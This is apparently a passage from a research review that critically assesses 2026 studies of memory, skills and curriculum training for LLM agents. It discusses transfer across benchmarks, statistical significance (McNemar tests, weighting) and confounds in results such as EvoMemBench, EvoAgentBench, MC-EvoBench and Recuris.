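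That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions for writing insights asked for general lessons without specifics, so the store probably held few algorithms to begin with. Some tasks must also have changed from failure to success by luck, and GPT-5 was asked how memory had helped even in those cases. One category covers the submission rules of the test environment, such as the exact phrase that marks a task as complete. These lessons may carry over because all six benchmarks ran in the same scaffold, and they would not help a developer who used another one.

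Another problem with the ranking is that the system retrieved the formats differently. It chose trajectories by comparing task descriptions, but chose the other formats by comparing them with a plan. Trajectories may have done worse partly because the ones it chose were less suitable.

A second test avoids this problem by using insights only. Kim and colleagues had a model guess the original task from each insight. They compared the 30% of insights that revealed the most about their task with the 30% that revealed the least. The least revealing insights led to better results on all three benchmarks tested, by 1.1 points on average. That supports their explanation, but the difference is about nine more successes in 870 attempts.

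They also present a mathematical argument. It splits the embedding of a memory into a general part, g, and a part specific to its domain, s, and defines abstraction as:

A = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ‖s‖²)

The usefulness of a memory for a new task is then how well g matches the task, minus a penalty for s. If the total size is fixed, a higher A means more of the useful part and less of the harmful one, so expected transfer rises with abstraction. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that specific details act as noise in a new domain. The model also doesn't account for advice that is too abstract to help, such as "Be careful".

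Memories also transfer between models to some extent, as they should if their useful content is mostly working habits. On the same three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% per attempt without memory, 51.8% with DeepSeek's insights, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 54.3% with its own.

### Borrowed memories that mislead

With memory, GPT-5-mini failed some tasks that it had solved without it. Kim and colleagues identify three main causes. First, a memory may look relevant to the new task but come from a problem with a different structure, so the agent starts from false assumptions. Second, an agent that has learned to test its own work may trust its results on superficial tests and overlook part of the specification. Third, the agent may apply a sound practice where it doesn't belong, which can lead it to over-engineer a simple solution or override the task's requirements.

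In one case, the agent had to complete a C++ program that converts ages into years on other planets. It retrieved a workflow for writing a file in the language R and followed the same pattern, overwriting the existing C++ files without checking how they were organised.

Insights can also cause trouble. Another agent was supposed to train a maze-navigation model properly and save five versions of it. It retrieved the advice to check that all the necessary files exist before starting an experiment that takes a lot of compute, took this as a reason to keep the run short, and failed the task.

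Using a model to select or rewrite memories did not improve results on the three benchmarks where the researchers compared methods. The agent solved 187 tasks with plain similarity search, 178 when a model chose the best three of 20 candidate memories, and 181 when the model instead rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the task. The researchers suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task which advice the agent will need.

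### How the weighting changes the result

The 3.7-point gain is a pooled average over all 491 tasks, so MLGym-Bench, which has 12 tasks, makes up about 2% of it. It would make up 17% if each benchmark counted equally. The paper pools tasks for its main results but weights benchmarks equally when it compares its method with Agent KB and ReasoningBank.

| Memory format | Gain, tasks pooled | Gain, benchmarks weighted equally |
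|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Workflows | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Summaries | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| Insights | +3.7 | +4.4 |

(The paper's rounded averages imply 1.1 rather than 1.0 for pooled trajectories.)

With trajectories, the agent solved five more tasks overall, but four fewer on Terminal-Bench and one fewer on MLGym-Bench. Its average score fell when every benchmark is weighted equally. The one-task loss on MLGym-Bench lowered that average by 1.4 points. If the agent had solved one more task there, the average would have risen by 0.9 points, so these results are weak evidence that trajectories do harm on average.

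The largest gain from insights on any benchmark was 8.3 points on MLGym-Bench. This also amounts to one more task, since the agent solved nine of the 12 instead of eight.

Both averages are legitimate. The pooled average estimates how many more tasks the agent would solve in a similar mixture. The equally weighted average estimates the gain on a typical benchmark, which is more relevant to claims about generalisation, but it is very sensitive to the result on the smallest benchmark.

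### A paired test of the 18 extra tasks

Each task was run with and without memory, so the results form pairs. Tasks with the same outcome in both conditions reveal nothing about which condition is better. Let b be the number of newly solved tasks and c the number of newly failed ones. If memory made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to fall into either group, as in a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

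z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. For insights, b − c is 18, but the paper doesn't report b and c separately. Any values of b and c with that difference would produce the same headline result.

| Newly solved | Newly failed | Tasks that changed | z | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 18 | 4.24 | Yes |
| 29 | 11 | 40 | 2.85 | Yes |
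| 51 | 33 | 84 | 1.96 | Barely |
| 69 | 51 | 120 | 1.64 | No |

The gain is therefore significant only if at most about 84 of the 491 tasks changed outcome. An exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, lowers the limit to 74.

The success rates for single attempts give some idea of how many tasks could change by luck. Without memory, GPT-5-mini solved 257 tasks at least once, but it failed 130 of its 771 attempts at them. Each task it solved inconsistently accounts for one or two of those failures, so there were between 65 and 130 of these tasks. Only some of them would change from solved to unsolved in three new attempts. Luck alone would probably not change 84 tasks, so the 18-task gain is more likely than not to be real. However, memory could have changed further outcomes in both directions, so only the paired results could show whether the gain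 is real.

The smaller gains are less certain. DeepSeek's gain of 13 tasks is statistically significant only if at most 43 tasks changed outcome, and Qwen3-Coder's gain of nine only if at most 21 did.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports this properly. Its memory method, DualPM, draws lessons from what went well and what went badly within each task. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, handles requests that need several tools and has to search for the tools first. The study ran 720 tasks in each condition and compared the paired answers with an exact McNemar test. Lessons from failures alone raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0%, a gain of 21 tasks (p ≤ 0.015). A p-value that low is possible only if fewer than about 70 of the 720 tasks changed outcome. The gain is smaller than 3.7 points, but the evidence that it isn't due to chance is stronger.

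### Why new domains need more benchmarks

A significant paired test would show that insights help on tasks like those in the six benchmarks, but not that they would help on a seventh benchmark, because the effect of memory may vary between benchmarks. The sample size for that broader claim is six benchmarks, not 491 tasks.

Suppose a study uses B benchmarks with n tasks each. The variance of its average gain, as an estimate for benchmarks in general, is:

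τ²/B + σ²/(B × n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true gain between benchmarks, and σ² is the variance between tasks within a benchmark. Adding tasks shrinks only the second term, so the uncertainty from sampling just six benchmarks would remain even with 10,000 tasks per benchmark.

GPT-5-mini's gains from insights on the six benchmarks were 0.0, 2.0, 4.0, 4.5, 7.8 and 8.3 points. The average is 4.4, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 7.8. If the agent had not solved one more MLGym-Bench task with insights than without them, the interval would run from −0.1 to 6.2, which includes zero.

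The interval is also valid only if the six benchmarks are a random sample of the domains in question. All six were coding benchmarks that shared a scaffold and a way of submitting work. The results are fairly good evidence that insights help a coding agent in a new coding environment, but almost no evidence about whether they help with chart reading or poster design.

### Starting with another domain's memory

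Other researchers have taken memory built on one task and used it on a less similar one. Some of these studies also let the agent learn from the new domain, so any gain may not come from the transferred memory alone.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* includes a small test with two simulated users. One mostly needs help with email and news, and the other with games and music. Each user's agent did its tasks under four conditions, and the table reports the average of the two directions.

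| Memory | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| The other user's, unchanged | 75.0% |
| Its own, built from scratch | 78.0% |
| The other user's, updated during the tasks | 78.5% |

The second row is the clearest measure of transfer, because the agent learned nothing from the new domain. Borrowed memory gave half the benefit of the agent's own memory. That gain is only about a dozen tasks, and the study reports no significance test for it. Both users' tasks come from the same simulator, so a lesson about how to search for tools would apply to either.

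Once the agent could learn from the new tasks, the borrowed memory made almost no difference (78.5% against 78.0%). In *From Memory to Skills*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit in a similar comparison. Their method, MSCE, turns recurring procedures into skills that the agent can call. They tested it on EvoAgentBench, which covers information retrieval, mathematics, software repair, programming and office work. Agents that started with memory and skills from a different domain before learning in the target domain did better than agents that learned only in the target domain. They did so in all six pairs of domains tested, by 2.56 to 5.13 points (3.93 on average).

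The result suggests that an agent needn't discard its memory when it moves to a new domain. But the second agent also had more experience in total. To show that the gain came specifically from the other domain, Tang and colleagues would have needed a third agent that spent the same extra effort in the target domain. The individual gains are also small in absolute terms. The programming scores are consistent with a test set of 39 tasks, where 2.56 points is one task and 5.13 is two.

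How the agent organises its experience also seems to matter. An agent that used a single flat store of everything it had done, instead of MSCE's structured memory, scored below an agent with no memory in three of the five domains. The stored experience came from the same domain as the test, so a change of subject didn't cause the lower scores.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2Evolve*, tested memory on a wider range of benchmarks. Their agent stores lessons, descriptions of expert roles and tools it has programmed itself. They built this memory on GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions for a general assistant, and started the agent with it on seven others, including household simulation, travel planning, online shopping and competition mathematics. They report that the agent did better on every benchmark than when it started with no memory, and about as well as when it started with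 memory built from a quarter of that benchmark's own data.

That is the broadest positive result of the group, though some of the gains must rest on few tasks. The two mathematics benchmarks have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The agent already scored 94.3% on the household tasks without starting from the GAIA memory, which left few tasks to improve on. GAIA is also an unusually varied source, since its questions involve web browsing, scientific reasoning and tool use. A memory from a narrower benchmark might transfer less well.

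Cheng and colleagues conclude that there was no negative transfer, but they base this on benchmark averages, which can hide new failures on individual tasks like those in the coding experiments.

An ablation in the same paper shows that one component can help much more on some benchmarks than on others. Removing the agent's ability to create tools lowered its average over all eight benchmarks by 10.3 points. Two-thirds of that drop came from GAIA, where the score fell from 76.3% to 21.7%. On household tasks and online shopping, it fell by about 0.2 points.

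### Transferring the settings and leaving the memories behind

Developers can apply a memory system's rules for finding and organising memories to a new benchmark, even if the memories themselves would be useless there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLVEMEM*, tested this with questions about long conversations. Their system repeatedly examines its wrong answers and adjusts its retrieval settings, such as how many memories to fetch and how to combine keyword search with search by meaning. They tuned the settings on one benchmark, LoCoMo, and applied them to another, MemBench.

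The system scored 54.3% on MemBench with settings tuned only on LoCoMo, 67.9% with settings tuned only on MemBench, and 79.2% with settings tuned on LoCoMo and then on MemBench. The researchers describe this as positive transfer, but they don't give a MemBench score for the untuned settings, so the effect of the LoCoMo tuning alone is unknown. Two older memory systems scored 57.1% on MemBench with the same model, slightly more than the system did with settings tuned only on LoCoMo.

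The 79.2% is hard to interpret for other reasons. The system selects settings by their score on the evaluation questions, so any tuning on MemBench is fitted to the test. The researchers also say their MemBench sample has 28 items, but neither 54.3% nor 79.2% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 28.

In *EvoDisco*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, the simulator of household chores, to train a policy for reorganising an agent's memory. The policy determines when to merge related memories, split an overloaded one, link two distant ones or reorder a chain of events. They then kept the policy fixed while the agent built a new memory for each of three other benchmarks. The table gives success rates on test tasks the agent had not seen.

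| Benchmark | No memory | Policy from ALFWorld | Policy from the target benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 32.5% | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| System administration | 72.7% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| Databases | 84.9% | 82.7% | 87.1% |

The transferred policy did worse than a policy trained on the target in all three cases. On shopping and databases, the agent did slightly better with no memory, but by only three tasks on each. Even the gain in system administration may not come from training on ALFWorld, because the agent built its memory from the target's own training tasks, and any reasonable way of organising that memory might have helped. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to run an untrained policy to find out.

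## Memory methods compared across kinds of task and against controls

Most tests of memory transfer involve one method and a few related benchmarks. They don't show whether the method would suit other kinds of task, or whether a gain comes from the stored experience or from something else that changed along with it. Researchers have run many methods on the same model to find out how widely each one works, and have added control conditions, such as giving the agent experience of an unrelated task, to find out whether the experience causes the gain.

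### Fifteen memory methods on one model

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 memory methods, all with DeepSeek V3.2 as the backbone model. It classifies memory tasks by scope (whether the agent has to remember things within one task or from one task to the next) and by content (knowledge or execution). Knowledge is what the agent needs to answer a question, and execution covers what it has done so far and which routines work.

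| | Knowledge | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Within one task | Questions about long texts that arrive in parts, with later parts correcting earlier ones | Long conversations in which the agent uses tools |
| Across tasks | Groups of questions that share a background text | Tool use, web search and household chores |

Most of the methods belong to three families. Retrieval methods store past text and fetch the entries most similar to the current task. General long-term methods extract facts and keep them up to date. Procedural methods store workflows, strategies or skills. Two other methods compress the current conversation, and another revises its own memory system.

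Gemini 3 Flash, which read the full text without any memory method, ranked first on the within-task knowledge questions. This mainly shows that a better model can help more than a memory method. DeepSeek V3.2 without memory is the fairer baseline, and some methods clearly helped it recall facts. Mem0, for example, raised its accuracy on questions about long chat histories from 32% to 52%. But when later text contradicted earlier facts, every method did worse than DeepSeek reading the text itself. On questions about a single changed fact, the best method scored 54%, compared with 65% for DeepSeek without memory.

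In the tool-use conversations, memory helped most when little of the conversation fitted into the model's input. With room for 16,000 tokens, ReasoningBank raised DeepSeek's success rate from 28.5% to 43.0%. With room for 128,000, it raised it from 39.5% to 48.0%. Three of the 15 methods lowered the success rate at the smaller size and six at the larger. (The results for 64,000 tokens are unreliable, because almost all the success rates in one column match partial-credit scores for a different group of tasks.)

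### Hard questions and a selection effect

Wang and colleagues tested knowledge across tasks with 884 questions about 120 background texts. They sorted the texts into easy, medium and hard by how well DeepSeek V3.2 did without memory. On the hard texts, DeepSeek scored 0% without memory and 13.0% with ACE, the best method. On the easy texts, it scored 52.1% without memory and at most 50.0% with it. They conclude that memory helps more on difficult tasks and can hurt on easy ones.

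The sorting could produce this pattern even if memory did nothing. Some texts counted as hard because DeepSeek was unlucky with them. A second run without memory would probably answer a few of those questions correctly and miss some on the easy texts that DeepSeek had first answered correctly by luck. Rerunning the baseline after the sorting and comparing memory with that new run would show how much of the pattern remains.

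The 13.0% also depends heavily on a few questions. It is an unweighted average over four categories, one of which has only nine hard questions, and ACE got three of those right. ACE averaged 6.3% over the other three.

### Different leaders for tools, web search and household tasks

The largest part of the comparison covers execution across tasks, including 200 tool-use tasks in four groups (files, vehicle control, trading and travel booking), 270 web-search questions and 200 household chores in ALFWorld. The table gives average ranks among 16 systems, where 1 is best. The paper reports the average for the best family of methods on each kind of task, and the other averages are calculated from its ranks for individual methods.

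| System | Tool use | Web search | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval methods | 5.4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| General long-term methods | 8.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Procedural methods | 9.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without memory | 13.5 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

A different family of memory methods leads in each column. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieval suits tool use because similar calls recur, that web search benefits from keeping evidence over time, and that procedural memory can store the routines that chores follow.

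The evidence that procedural memory methods do better on chores is weak. The three families of methods are within one rank of each other, and the best single method, A-MEM, is a general long-term method with an average rank of 1.8. One procedural method, SkillWeaver, ranked slightly below DeepSeek without memory.

Results for a single method can vary even more across tasks than results for a family of methods. ACE raised success from 57.8% to 82.2% on chores that involve moving two objects, but lowered it from 60.7% to 21.4% on chores that involve cooling something and from 54% to 14% on trading tasks.

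The best methods for tool use also used many more tokens. Agents with retrieval memory used about 3.5 times as many on these tasks as DeepSeek alone. ReasoningBank had the second-best average rank and used only about 1.4 times as many.

Each agent in these comparisons started with an empty memory and learned from earlier tasks in the same group, so none of these figures measures transfer between environments. Wang and colleagues tested transfer separately by building a memory in one environment, freezing it and using it in another. Transfer was fairly consistently positive between groups of tool-use tasks, but less stable and often neutral or negative between types of household chore.

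Their explanation is that tool-use tasks share steps such as checking the current state and verifying the result, while the chores differ more in what they require. This may be right, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because all the chores take place in the same simulator with the same basic actions, whereas trading and travel booking use different functions.

### Shared procedures in EvoAgentBench

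When a memory method fails on a new task, the training tasks may simply have contained nothing useful for it. Gao and colleagues designed EvoAgentBench to rule this out. They built it as follows:

1. They took 2,605 tasks from four benchmarks of web research, programming problems, software repair and office work. Three models attempted each task four times.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task, its correct answer and all the attempts. It then wrote cards describing procedures that could be reused, with the conditions under which each one applies.
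3. Three models judged whether similar cards described the same procedure. If they all agreed, the cards were merged, and a human expert decided the other cases. This reduced 7,326 cards to 170 procedures, after the researchers had set aside those that were too general or occurred in only one task.
4. They linked two tasks if both used at least one of these procedures.
5. They chose test tasks that each had a link to a training task, favouring tasks that models had not already solved reliably.

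The result is 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks. On average, a test task shares a procedure with at least eight training tasks.

A procedure can be useful without revealing an answer, as one programming problem shows. The agent has to count the ways to turn one string into another by repeatedly moving the end of the string to the front. An agent that copies the string for every possible position passes the small examples but runs out of time on strings of up to 500,000 characters. The card's recommendation is an algorithm that searches for all the positions in a single pass. Another problem where repeated copying is too slow would need the same correction, but the first problem's answer would not help solve it.

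Links are more informative in some of the four kinds of work than in others. In web research, the average task is linked to 231 others, about 40% of the possible links, so many of the shared procedures must be fairly general search habits. Links also never connect tasks from different kinds of work, so all the gains are held-in.

### Gains and losses in 24 comparisons

Gao and colleagues tested three automatic methods, each of which learned from its own attempts at the training tasks:

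- Memento retrieves the past case most similar to the new task.
- ReasoningBank retrieves written strategies that it has distilled from past attempts.
- GEPA refines a single prompt during training and uses it for every test task.

They also tested curated skills, which they wrote from the cards for the training tasks. Two scaffolds, three backbone models and four kinds of work gave 24 comparisons per method, each averaged over three runs. The table shows the average gain in points for each model, the number of comparisons in which the method lowered the score, and its largest loss.

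| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma 4 31B | Losses | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 | −36.3 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 | −10.9 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 | −12.3 |
| Curated skills | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 | None |

The curated skills helped in all 24 comparisons, and every automatic method did harm in some. But many of these differences are small compared with their uncertainty. If the scores with and without a method were independent, the standard error of the gain would be:

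SE(gain) = √(SE(with)² + SE(without)²)

Most scores have standard errors between 3 and 6 points, so the standard error of a typical gain is about 7 points. Twelve of the 17 losses are smaller than one standard error. Only two losses (Memento's 36.3 points and GEPA's 12.3) are statistically significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 24 gains from curated skills are.

This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty. Both scores in a comparison come from the same tasks, so a test set that happens to be hard lowers both. A paired analysis, like the one described for coding memories, would be more precise. The consistent gains from curated skills are also stronger evidence than any single gain. If the skills had no effect, 24 gains in a row would be extremely unlikely, even allowing for the reuse of each test task in six comparisons.

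Memento's large loss came on software repair with Qwen3.5-27B and a small scaffold called Nanobot, where success fell from 45.8% to 9.5%. Gao and colleagues think Memento retrieved cases that looked similar but needed different solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method and model gained 2.9 points on the same repairs with the other scaffold, OpenClaw. Nanobot may have used the retrieved cases poorly. The average depends heavily on this one result. In its other seven comparisons with Qwen3.5-27B, Memento gained an average of 2.5 points.

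GEPA did better than the curated skills in one area, software repair with Gemma 4 31B. Its single prompt added 17.3 points with OpenClaw and 20.2 with Nanobot, while the curated skills added 7.7 and 9.5. But with OpenClaw and Qwen3.5-27B, GEPA's prompt for office work caused its 12.3-point loss.

ReasoningBank was among the best methods in both benchmarks. It ranked second overall for execution across tasks in EvoMemBench, and here it raised the average for all three models. But it lowered the score in a quarter of the comparisons, so a method with a good average rank can still lower a particular agent's score.

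### Extra information behind the curated skills

A developer could not deploy the curated skills as a method. The system chooses skills for a test task using a label that identifies the procedures the task needs, and Gao and colleagues assigned these labels with the help of the task's correct answer and earlier attempts at it. The label does not reveal the answer, but the agent may learn from it which approach will work, and choosing an approach is often a large part of the problem.

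The skills had other advantages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the original cards after reading the correct answers to the training tasks and comparing attempts by three models. The automatic methods had only their own model's attempts and a verdict on each. Gao and colleagues argue that their design favours the automatic methods because their experience comes from the same model and scaffold as the test. That may help, but these methods also had less information and possibly a weaker model writing the memories.

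The results therefore show that the training tasks contain useful procedures and that these models can follow them. They don't show whether automatic methods fail because they write worse lessons or because they retrieve the wrong ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the agent the curated skills through ordinary similarity search, or use the labels to choose ReasoningBank's strategies. Gao and colleagues cite SkillsBench, which has 84 tasks in 11 domains, as another case where curated skills did much better than skills agents wrote themselves.

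### A reset world in Minecraft

An agent may do better on a later task without having learned anything. In Minecraft, for example, it might still be carrying a pickaxe from the previous task or be standing next to a forest. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, remove these advantages. After the agent has gathered experience, they reset the world and empty its inventory, so that only its stored memory carries over. The agent then attempts a target task under one of four conditions:

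- **No experience:** the agent starts without a memory.
- **Related experience:** its memory comes from tasks with the same kind of preparation but a different final object.
- **Unrelated experience:** its memory comes from other tasks.
- **Shuffled experience:** its memory comes from the related tasks, attempted in a different order.

Comparing related experience with none shows whether the memory helps. The unrelated condition shows whether the content matters, since having any memory could change how an agent behaves. The shuffled condition is meant to show whether the agent has learned from the order of the steps. Related, unrelated and shuffled experience all involve the same number of steps in the game.

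The table shows the average share of stages completed in three groups of target tasks, with five runs per condition.

| Target task | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another kind of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Making a wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Making a stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience did not raise the share of completed stages in any group. To measure the effect of its content, Song and colleagues subtract the average of the two control conditions:

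specific gain = related − (unrelated + shuffled) / 2

The gain is 5 points for the wood tasks and zero for both kinds of tool. The 95% interval for the wood tasks runs from −72 to +82 points, and the gain comes from a single run. Without that run, the result would be a loss of about 19 points.

On the wood tasks, agents scored 20 points higher with related experience than with unrelated experience, but no higher than with no experience. Comparing only the two kinds of experience would therefore have made related experience look helpful. On the tool tasks, agents did worse with every kind of memory than with none. If this is not due to chance, the problem may be how the agent uses its memory rather than what the memory contains.

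Still, this is weak evidence that experience doesn't transfer, because even a large effect could go unnoticed in five runs and the agents were very poor at the game. In a separate test on 12 longer chains of tasks, the best agent completed 8.4% of the stages. Of 42 attempts that involved collecting wood, the three best agents made planks in 20 to 23 and a crafting table in at most two. An agent can't use a lesson about stone tools if it can't make a crafting table.

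The experience also contained few successes. Agents completed only 8% to 15% of the stages while gathering related experience, and none in the unrelated and shuffled conditions. The shuffled condition therefore differs from the related one in its lack of successes as well as its order. A better test would use agents that usually succeed at the source tasks and sometimes fail at the target.

### From 16 training tasks to 86 new ones

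*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test with a much more capable agent, using the retail tasks in τ²-bench. Its system, Recuris, combines a library of skills with a list of the customer's requests. Recuris doesn't mark a request as done until the shop's database confirms the change, even if the agent has told the customer that everything is settled.

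To build the memory, a second agent reads failed attempts at 16 training tasks and proposes changes to the skills, the list or the rules for using them. The system tests each change on 12 other tasks before accepting it. The remaining 86 tasks are kept for the final test.

The researchers ran this process three times and tested nine versions of the memory. Without any learned content, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of its attempts at the 86 tasks. Eight versions raised this rate by 9.0 to 17.4 percentage points, and each gain was statistically significant. The ninth had a fault that stopped the agent from consulting it, and its gain of 3.8 points was not significant. This accidental control supports the view that the learned content caused the other gains.

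The largest gain, 17.4 points, should be treated with caution because it came from an intermediate version, and the final version from the same run gained 9.3. A developer choosing between them using only the 12 selection tasks might not have picked the better one. When Yu and colleagues tested the unchanged starting memory twice, the two averages were equal, but the 95% interval for the difference was about seven points either way. A difference of a few points between versions is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

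Most of the improvement seems to come from the list of requests. The next table shows success over all 114 retail tasks, including the 28 that the researchers used to build and select the memory.

| Parts of Recuris in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.1% |
| Skills only | 60.1% |
| List of requests only | 82.0% |
| Both | 83.6% |

The plain agent often found out what it needed to do but didn't do it. In 42% of the attempts that required a change to the database, it made none. In one case, a customer wanted to return three items and exchange an e-reader. The agent confirmed the details, promised to take care of the request and ended the conversation without filing anything. With Recuris, both requests stayed on the list until the agent had completed them.

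This list comes partly from experience. On four other models, the empty version of Recuris made no measurable difference, so the system had to learn what to track and when to check it. But the result gives little support to the idea that an agent improves by collecting a library of lessons, because the skills added only 1.5 points once the list was in place, which could be chance.

The study also lacks a condition with unrelated experience, like the one in MC-EvoBench. A list that Recuris had learned from another domain might have helped at the retail desk too, since unfinished requests are a problem in many kinds of work. If it had helped, that would have been good evidence of a general gain. The 86 test tasks involve the same shop, policy and tools as the 16 training tasks, so the study supports only the weakest claim about generalisation, that an agent does better on new tasks in the same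 environment.

### Limits on the gain from a learned memory

Yu and colleagues built separate memories for the airline tasks and found no clear gain. They tested two of them, one on 25 new tasks where the agent already succeeded in 73% of attempts, and the other on 29 where it succeeded in 81%. They conclude that few failures remained that the memory could fix. The small number of tasks is at least as much of a problem. Preventing a third of the remaining failures would have added only about two successful tasks in either test, which would be hard to distinguish from luck.

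A model's room for improvement limits how much it can gain from a memory but does not predict how much it will gain. The researchers gave the retail memory, unchanged, to other models and tested them on all 114 tasks. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 72.4% to 87.9%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose only from 73.5% to 78.3%. A model benefits if it makes the mistakes that the memory corrects, and two models with equal scores can make different mistakes.

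On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks have little in common, the system tried 13 times to learn a shared memory and accepted no changes. Yu and colleagues then let the agent learn from its failures on each task and try the same task again, up to four times. It solved 53 of 87 tasks, compared with 30 for the plain agent in one attempt. But an agent with an unchanged memory solved 51 in four attempts, so almost all of the improvement came from the extra tries.

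The retail and Minecraft results are compatible. The retail agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts before it learned anything, and its failures followed a pattern that one change could correct. The Minecraft agents rarely got past the opening steps. The retail test was also larger, with 86 tasks and four attempts at each, compared with five runs per condition in Minecraft.

### Whole-task skills and subtask skills

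Transfer may also depend on how much of a task each stored skill covers. A skill for an entire shopping request may suit only that request, while one for logging in could help with many others. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Break It Down, Pass It On* with 11 models on three benchmarks covering phone and computer apps, office documents and data science.

One agent worked through each task as a whole and stored one skill at the end. Another divided each task into subtasks and stored a skill after each one. The skills were either written notes or Python functions, and the agents could retrieve them in later tasks. The table shows the average change in score compared with the same agent without a memory.

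| Source of each skill | Written notes | Python functions |
|---|---|---|
| A whole task | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| A subtask | +1.9 | +0.5 |

The two agents have different skills, but also only one of them plans subtasks. To check whether the planning explains the result, Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the other agent's stored skills. It did better with these than with its own on all three benchmarks, so the skills themselves seem to matter.

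Memory's effects are small compared with the effect of dividing the task into subtasks. On the AppWorld benchmark, without memory, the whole-task agent averaged 10.4% and the subtask agent 14.8%. Adding written subtask skills raised the subtask agent's average to 16.5%. Researchers who introduced subtasks and skills together could easily have credited the skills with the entire improvement.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On AppWorld, whole-task notes raised Qwen3-235B from 7.4% to 18.0% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 27.3% to 17.0%. With whole-task Python functions, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 1.0%. Written notes generally had the advantage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with Python functions for subtasks, which raised its score from 68.3% to 77.5%.

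Feng and colleagues also tried to predict which skills would be useful. They measured how closely a skill matches real tasks and how evenly its relevance is spread across them. Neither measure alone predicted success, but their product did. Abstraction alone was not enough, which refines the finding that abstract memories transfer better than raw ones.

### Outdated procedures

A stored procedure can also become wrong when the task changes. For example, an agent that has learned to buy the cheapest item in each category may choose wrongly once the shop introduces a discount on a more expensive pair. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3 8B, on this kind of problem. The stored procedure was to search for each product, reject items of the wrong kind, pick the cheapest and add up the prices.

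In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $8 together, but another pair cost $7 after a discount. Other tasks required several units of each product, replaced the search results with a table, or stated the discount as a general rule that the model had to apply. The model worked with the original procedure, a reworded version, a version adapted to tables, or no procedure. In 32 runs, it made none of the errors that Cao had predicted would result from following the original procedure too closely.

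This is limited evidence that outdated memories are harmless. Each combination of task and procedure ran only once, and at most 18 of the 32 runs paired a stored procedure with a task where it could have caused a predicted error. Even if those 18 runs were independent, finding no errors in them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

In an earlier trial, the model made a mistake that the procedures may have caused. When given two of them, it chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20 and reached a total of $36.80, although it had found the correct total of $20.00 without any procedures. Both procedures told it to choose the lowest price, so following them doesn't explain the error. Cao found no recurring cause in follow-up tests.

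The tasks were also unusually easy to check against the procedure, because each prompt was short and contained all the prices and discount rules. On a longer task, an agent may have to look for evidence that its memory is out of date.

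## Training curricula and tests in unfamiliar environments

Training changes an agent's weights, which the agent can't ignore the way it can ignore an outdated memory. Researchers test whether a trained skill carries over by training an agent in one environment and then testing it in others without further training. Two studies from 2026 did this with small models and text simulators, and their results conflict on whether training in one environment usually helps or harms an agent in others.

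### How reinforcement learning uses whole attempts

Both studies train agents with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the scores of eight attempts at the same task. If Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely, whether or not the action affected the outcome. The agent may therefore learn habits that work only in the training environment.

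If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. That is one reason to use a curriculum. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Xi and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). Before training, the 3B model solved 2.3% of the hard tasks in TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items. If every hard task had that success rate, the model could learn from only about 17% of groups of attempts. After training on the easy tasks alone, it solved 49.4% of the hard ones. If every hard task had that higher rate, it could learn from 99% of groups.

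### Easy tasks before hard ones

Besides TextCraft, the study used WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid of rooms).

Skill carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones within the same environment. The untrained 7B model scored 17.4% on hard WebShop tasks. Training on easy tasks raised this to 77.5%, and training on hard tasks raised it only slightly more, to 81.4%. This is good evidence for the second of the four claims about generalisation, that an agent does better on harder tasks in the same environment.

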